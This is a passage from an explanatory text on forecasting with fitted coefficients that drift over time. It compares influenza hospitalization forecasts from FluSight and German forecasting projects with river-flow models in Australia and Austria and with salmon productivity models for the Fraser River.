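Larger comparisons come from forecasting hubs, where many teams predict the same target before the outcome is known, so they cannot choose settings using the test data. FluSight, the CDC's influenza hub, collected weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026 for the United States, each state and Washington, D.C. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams contributed 53 models, of which 39 had enough forecasts to be ranked.

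The main score is the weighted interval score, which hubs in several countries use. Each team submits quantiles, such as the number of admissions that it gives a 10% chance of not exceeding. For K quantiles q₁ to q_K at levels τ₁ to τ_K, and an outcome y, the score is

WIS = (1/K) × the sum over k of 2 (1[y < q_k] − τ_k)(q_k − y)

where 1[y < q_k] is 1 if the outcome is below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The table shows how it treats a narrow and a wide forecast with the same median.

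| 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Score if 110 people are admitted | Score if 150 are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 120 | 6 | 39 |
| 50, 100, 150 | 10 | 23 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one if admissions stay near 100, but worse if they jump. Teams therefore get the best average score by stating their true uncertainty.

FluSight compares each model's score with that of a baseline that carries forward last week's admissions. Only 12 of the 39 models consistently beat this baseline in every jurisdiction. The FluSight ensemble was one of them and ranked seventh overall. An AI model from Google ranked first, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026).

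The ensemble did worst when admissions changed quickly. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 95% intervals did not capture either the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January.

A simple calculation shows why peaks are hard to forecast and why the baseline is hard to beat there. Suppose the growth rate falls steadily from 0.05 to −0.05 per day over two weeks, so that infections rise for a week and then return to their starting level. A forecaster who holds the growth rate at 0.05 predicts twice the actual number for the end of the two weeks, while the baseline, which predicts no change, is exactly right. If growth had been steady at 0.05 over the previous two weeks, the forecaster would have been right for that period and the baseline would have been too low by half. Scores averaged over the season include both situations, so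 a model can rank well overall despite poor forecasts at the peak.

### Respiratory infections in Germany

Forecasts for Germany had the same problem at the peak. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluates eight models that forecast visits to family doctors and hospital admissions for acute respiratory infections in real time. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most of the models beat simple benchmarks. But many predicted a curve that was too flat and turned down too early. For hospital admissions, they predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier projects of this kind, did not consistently beat the individual models.

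Models that have learned when the peak usually comes would be expected to turn early. A trial run on the previous season is consistent with this. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, tested a seasonal time-series model and two machine-learning models on German hospital admissions from November 2023 to September 2024. The models had difficulty with that winter's unusual double peak. Admissions among people aged 5 to 59 stayed high into the summer, and the machine-learning models forecast too few, apparently because they had fitted the historical pattern too closely. They did better for older people, whose season was more typical.

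Calibration was still good for total admissions. The 95% intervals mostly contained 90% to 95% of the outcomes up to four weeks ahead, whereas the best Ebola forecasts were no longer well calibrated at three weeks. Wolffram and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier COVID-19 forecasts to the disease rather than to better methods, since respiratory infections follow the seasons and neither government measures nor changes in behaviour were likely to matter much during the test. Wide intervals around the peaks also helped.

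### What hub rankings can say about model type

FluSight labels its models as statistical, mechanistic, machine learning or ensemble. "Mechanistic" can cover SIR models with a fixed rate, a held rate or a rate driven by humidity, so the label does not show how a model treats the rate. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, compared the types over ten seasons and found that none was consistently the best. Up to 2019/20, the target was visits to doctors for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the four later seasons studied, the target was hospital admissions, and there was no consistent difference.

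Teams also differ in skill. Hines and colleagues found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. If experienced teams prefer one type of model, that type will look better than it is. The same caution applies to Google's first place. It shows that a machine-learning model can outperform the other entries in a moderate influenza season, but it does not show which part of the model was responsible.

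Seasonal influenza is also an easy case for models that contain no transmission rate. Data from past winters already reflect the usual rise and fall of β and S, so a statistical model can reproduce their combined effect without estimating each separately. A new disease has no such data, and in Western Area even the AR(1) model could only follow recent cases.

An SIR model might have an advantage at the peak, because it can predict a turn from the falling number of susceptible people even in a winter unlike earlier ones. Wolffram and colleagues suggest this, but they left such models out because the German admissions combined several diseases, each with its own pool of susceptible people. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, has since begun to publish separate admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus, so forecasters can now try a mechanistic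 model on each.

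## The same problem in river-flow and fish-stock models

Hydrologists and fisheries biologists also fit coefficients to past data and use them to predict the future, though often over years or decades instead of weeks. In Australia and Austria, constant coefficients gave clearly wrong river flows once the climate had changed, even though river water does not multiply as infections do. The errors were far smaller than those in epidemic forecasts.

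### How a rainfall–runoff model works

A rainfall–runoff model follows rain through several stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater, until it evaporates or reaches the river. Its coefficients set how much a store can hold, how readily the water evaporates and how fast the store drains. In HBV, a widely used model of this type, the soil store follows two rules:

share of rain and snowmelt that runs off = (M / F)^B

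evaporation = E × M / L, but never more than E

M is the water in the soil, F is the most the soil can hold, and E is the evaporation that the day's weather would cause if the ground were wet. Hydrologists adjust the coefficients F, B and L until the model matches past river flows. If the soil can hold 200 mm of water and now holds 100 mm, a quarter of today's rain runs off when B is 2, and an eighth when B is 3. The runoff then passes through further stores, which release part of their water each day.

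In the terms used for epidemics, M is a state, the weather is a driver, and F, B and L are parameters. A dry decade lowers M, and the model already accounts for that, just as an SIR model accounts for the falling number of susceptible people. The same F, B and L should therefore work in both wet and dry decades.

### Wet and dry decades in Australia

In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (2012), Coron, Andréassian and colleagues checked this with three models in 216 catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river) in south-east Australia. Most of the records ran from 1974 to 2006. The 1980s were wetter than average in most catchments, and the last years were much drier. The team fitted each model to every ten-year stretch of a record, then ran it on every other ten-year stretch that did not overlap. This gave about 125 tests per catchment.

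They compared each error with the error of the same model fitted to the target decade, to isolate the effect of moving the coefficients. The table gives the typical increase in error.

| Model | Coefficients | Decades with similar rainfall | Fitted to a decade with 15% more rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20% | 30% |

River-flow models fitted to a wet decade overestimated the flow in a dry one, and underestimated it in the reverse case. When average rainfall differed by 10–20% between the two decades, the predicted average flow was typically off by about 20%.

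Small mistakes in estimating evaporation can cause errors of this size. In a catchment with the median rainfall of 860 mm a year and the median runoff of 120 mm, about 740 mm evaporates. If the model underestimates evaporation by 2%, it adds an extra 15 mm to the river, and the modelled flow is 12% too high. This may be why Coron and colleagues found the largest errors in catchments where little of the rain becomes runoff.

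The choice of fitting decade mattered much more in some catchments than in others. Coefficients from any decade gave much the same flows for the Rose River. For Pranjip Creek, the simulated flows for 1978–1987 ranged widely and were generally higher when the coefficients came from a wetter decade. The team could not explain such differences by the catchments' characteristics.

The large number of tests overstates the evidence, because a 33-year record contains only three separate decades. Most of the wet years also came first, so changes in land use or measurement over the same period could account for some of the error. But the models used observed rainfall, so none of the error came from inaccurate weather forecasts.

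A French test gave a more reassuring result. In *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models*, Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009) ran GR4J in 600 catchments and scored it by its efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. The median was 0.80 in ordinary tests on new years and 0.79 when the climate differed. But this score, which they calculated on the square roots of the flows, changes little when the average flow is wrong. If those square roots typically vary by half their mean, raising every simulated flow by 10% lowers the efficiency by only about 0.01, so a model could score well and still give a water planner the wrong annual total.

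### Did the catchments change?

In 2011, Merz, Parajka and Blöschl reported a similar failure in Austria. They fitted the HBV runoff model to 273 catchments for 1976–1981, then ran the fitted model with the weather of 2001–2006. It overestimated median flows by 15% and high flows by 35%.

*Why does a conceptual hydrological model fail to correctly predict discharge changes* (Duethmann, Blöschl and Parajka, 2020) examines this question in 156 catchments without glaciers or large dams. With coefficients fitted to 1978–1982, the model predicted that annual flow would rise by 118 mm between 1978 and 2013, but it rose by only 18 mm. Rainfall apparently increased by 159 mm, and evaporation took up nearly all of the increase.

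They then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The average gap between the simulated and observed trends was 95 mm, and the table shows how much each change reduced it.

| Change | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Fitting to 25 years instead of 5 | 5 mm or less |
| Also fitting to annual flows or to snow cover | 5 mm or less |
| A more physical formula for evaporation | 5 mm or less |
| Rainfall from a constant set of gauges | 39 mm |
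| The same, corrected for rain and snow that gauges miss | 47 mm |
| Evaporation that follows the growth of vegetation | 36 mm |
| Corrected rainfall and vegetation together | 90 mm |

Part of the problem was in the rainfall data. Austria had about 800 rain gauges in the late 1970s and 1,050 around 2000, and the original rainfall maps used all the gauges available at the time. With a constant set of gauges, the increase in rainfall shrank from 159 to 121 mm. Most of the rest came from a process the original model left out. Satellite images showed changes in plant growth, and a longer growing season lets plants draw more water from the soil.

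If hydrologists had instead let a coefficient such as L drift, the model would probably have matched the flows, and they might have concluded that the soil was changing. But about 40% of that drift would have compensated for the new rain gauges. An epidemiologist who treats an expansion of testing as a rise in transmission makes the same mistake.

Extrapolating the drift would also have failed. The model's average overestimate grew by 15–18 percentage points between the first five-year period and the sixth, or about 3 points per period, and then shrank in the seventh. Refitting the coefficients in the sixth period and holding them fixed would have worked better than projecting further drift.

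Sometimes the catchment really does change. Duethmann and colleagues cite a study in South Australia in which a model improved when the capacity of its soil store was allowed to follow a linear trend, which the researchers attributed to new farm dams. But in south-western Australia, other researchers added a threshold and a non-linear term to their model, and a single set of constants could then reproduce both dry years and other years, which the original model could not do. Similarly, an epidemic model can replace a time-varying transmission rate with a constant rule for how people respond to deaths.

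In other cases, a model fails in a changed climate because the fitting procedure misses constant coefficients that would have worked. In a test of five models in 86 Australian catchments, also cited by Duethmann and colleagues, this explained 35% or 55% of the failures, depending on how strictly the researchers defined good performance.

### Salmon and the Ricker model

Fisheries biologists use the Ricker model to predict how many adult offspring, called recruits, a given number of spawning fish will produce:

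log(recruits / spawners) = a + b × spawners + noise

The productivity a is the logarithm of the number of recruits per spawner when there are few fish. The coefficient b is normally negative, because crowded fish compete for food and space. In the standard version both are constant.

In *Fraser River Sockeye Production Dynamics*, Peterman and Dorner (2011) let the parameter *a* vary over time. They wrote the report for a Canadian public inquiry into the decline of sockeye salmon in British Columbia's Fraser River, and used data on 64 stocks from Washington State to Alaska. They assumed that *a* follows a random walk with yearly steps, as many epidemic models assume log β follows one with daily steps, and estimated *a* with a Kalman filter.

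The Early Stuart stock from the Fraser produced almost 20 recruits per spawning female around 1965, and about 3 in the latest years. The standard Ricker model, fitted to all the years, gives about 8 when spawners are few. If half of the fish are female and crowding is negligible, each female needs two surviving offspring to keep the stock level. With 8 recruits per female, a fishery could catch 75% of the fish without shrinking the stock. But if the true number is 3, catching 75% leaves 0.75 fish per female, and the stock shrinks by more than 60% in one generation.

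Large changes in productivity are common. In *Historical trends in productivity of 120 Pacific pink, chum, and sockeye salmon* (Dorner, Peterman and Haeseker, 2008), a stock's highest productivity was on average 5.4 to 7.9 times its lowest.

### Falling productivity or too many spawners?

Holding productivity constant also distorted the rest of the model. Some people had blamed the decline on earlier efforts to rebuild the stocks, arguing that too many spawners in one year harm the young fish of the following years. Peterman and Dorner tested this with the Larkin model, which adds the number of spawners in each of the three previous years to the Ricker equation. With constant productivity, the Larkin model fitted clearly better than the Ricker model in 12 of the 19 Fraser stocks. When productivity could vary, it fitted clearly better in only 3. They concluded that holding productivity constant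 had probably produced at least some of the apparent harm from earlier spawners.

The opposite error can occur when crowding in earlier years really does reduce survival and a freely varying a absorbs the effect. Falling productivity explains the Quesnel stock's decline in the Ricker model, but growing numbers of spawners explain most of it in the Larkin model. The Larkin explanation supports catching more fish, while the Ricker explanation supports catching fewer. Both versions of the Larkin model fitted the Quesnel data clearly better, so crowding is the more likely explanation there.

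For the other stocks, the best evidence against crowding comes from comparing rivers. Productivity fell in many stocks from Washington to south-east Alaska, including some with normal or low numbers of spawners. An epidemiologist can make a similar comparison when transmission falls at the same time in cities with very different levels of immunity.

For six of the 19 Fraser stocks, the filter detected no change in productivity under the better-fitting model. Peterman and Dorner caution that this can mean either that productivity was stable or that the counts were too few or too noisy to show a trend.

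*Comparison of parameter estimation methods for detecting climate-induced changes in productivity* (Peterman, Pyper and Grout, 2000) tested how the choice of estimation method affects fishing decisions, whereas the comparisons above measure how well models fit the past. It simulated stocks whose productivity changed with the climate, updated the estimates every year and set fishing targets from them. The Kalman filter led to larger total catches than standard regression, a bias-corrected regression or a policy of always catching the same share. The simulations favoured the Kalman filter, which allows for changing productivity, because productivity varied in all of them. Much of the benefit could also disappear when managers failed to meet their targets.

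### What carries over from epidemics

In all three fields, a coefficient fitted to old conditions pulls the forecast back towards those conditions, and a drifting coefficient can also reflect a missing process or a change in the data, as it did in the consumer–resource simulation. How long a constant remains useful differs between the fields, because errors grow differently in each.

An error in an epidemic's growth rate compounds from day to day, but an error in a river model's starting water level shrinks as the water drains away. If a store releases a tenth of its contents each day, only 23% of the error remains after two weeks. A wrong evaporation coefficient causes a lasting error that levels off, like the 20% error in Australia. Such an error is tolerable for many purposes, though probably not for deciding how much water a city can take from a river in a dry decade.

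Salmon numbers do multiply, but only once per generation, which is about four years for most Fraser sockeye. If a is 0.5 too high, a forecast of the next generation from counted spawners is too high by a factor of 1.6. The error compounds only if the forecaster also predicts the generation after that, and crowding then limits its growth.

The number of observations per change also differs. Epidemiologists may have two to four weeks of daily counts before transmission changes again. Hydrologists have thousands of daily flows per decade, but these contain only a few changes in climate, which may be why fitting to 25 years instead of 5 did not help in Austria. Salmon biologists have the least data, with one count per year. Early Stuart's a fell by about 0.05 per year. If the yearly noise in log recruits per spawner is 0.7, a plausible figure for such data, the standard error of the slope takes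 about 13 years of data to fall to 0.05 and about 21 years to fall to half that. The rule for epidemics, that estimating a drift helps only if its standard error is smaller than the drift, is therefore a reason not to project trends in most salmon stocks.

The estimates are also old by the time anyone can use them. Peterman and Dorner's series, published in 2011, end with fish whose parents spawned in 2004.

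The driver is easiest to forecast for rivers, at least over a few days, because rain enters the model directly and meteorologists forecast it. The slower influences on the coefficients, such as plant growth, are harder to forecast. Satellites can measure past plant growth, but a hydrologist simulating the 2050s needs a model of how plants will respond to the climate.

For salmon, biologists often do not know the driver. In seven of the nine Fraser stocks with counts of young fish, survival had fallen after the juvenile stage, which suggests a cause at sea or on the way there. *Statistical Models of Pacific Salmon that Include Environmental Variables* (Peterman, Pyper and colleagues) reports that past attempts to add river or ocean measurements have had mixed success. It recommends using only drivers that vary together over at least as wide an area as the salmon do. By this standard, the temperature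 of a single stream could not explain a decline shared by stocks from Washington to Alaska.

When the cause of changes in productivity is unknown, assuming that productivity will stay at its latest value is a reasonable default, but it can fail suddenly. In 2009, preseason forecasts for Fraser River sockeye were favourable, but so few fish returned that the fishery closed for the third year in a row. A forecast for 2010 that assumed the same low productivity would have been far too low, because sockeye returned in extraordinary numbers that year.
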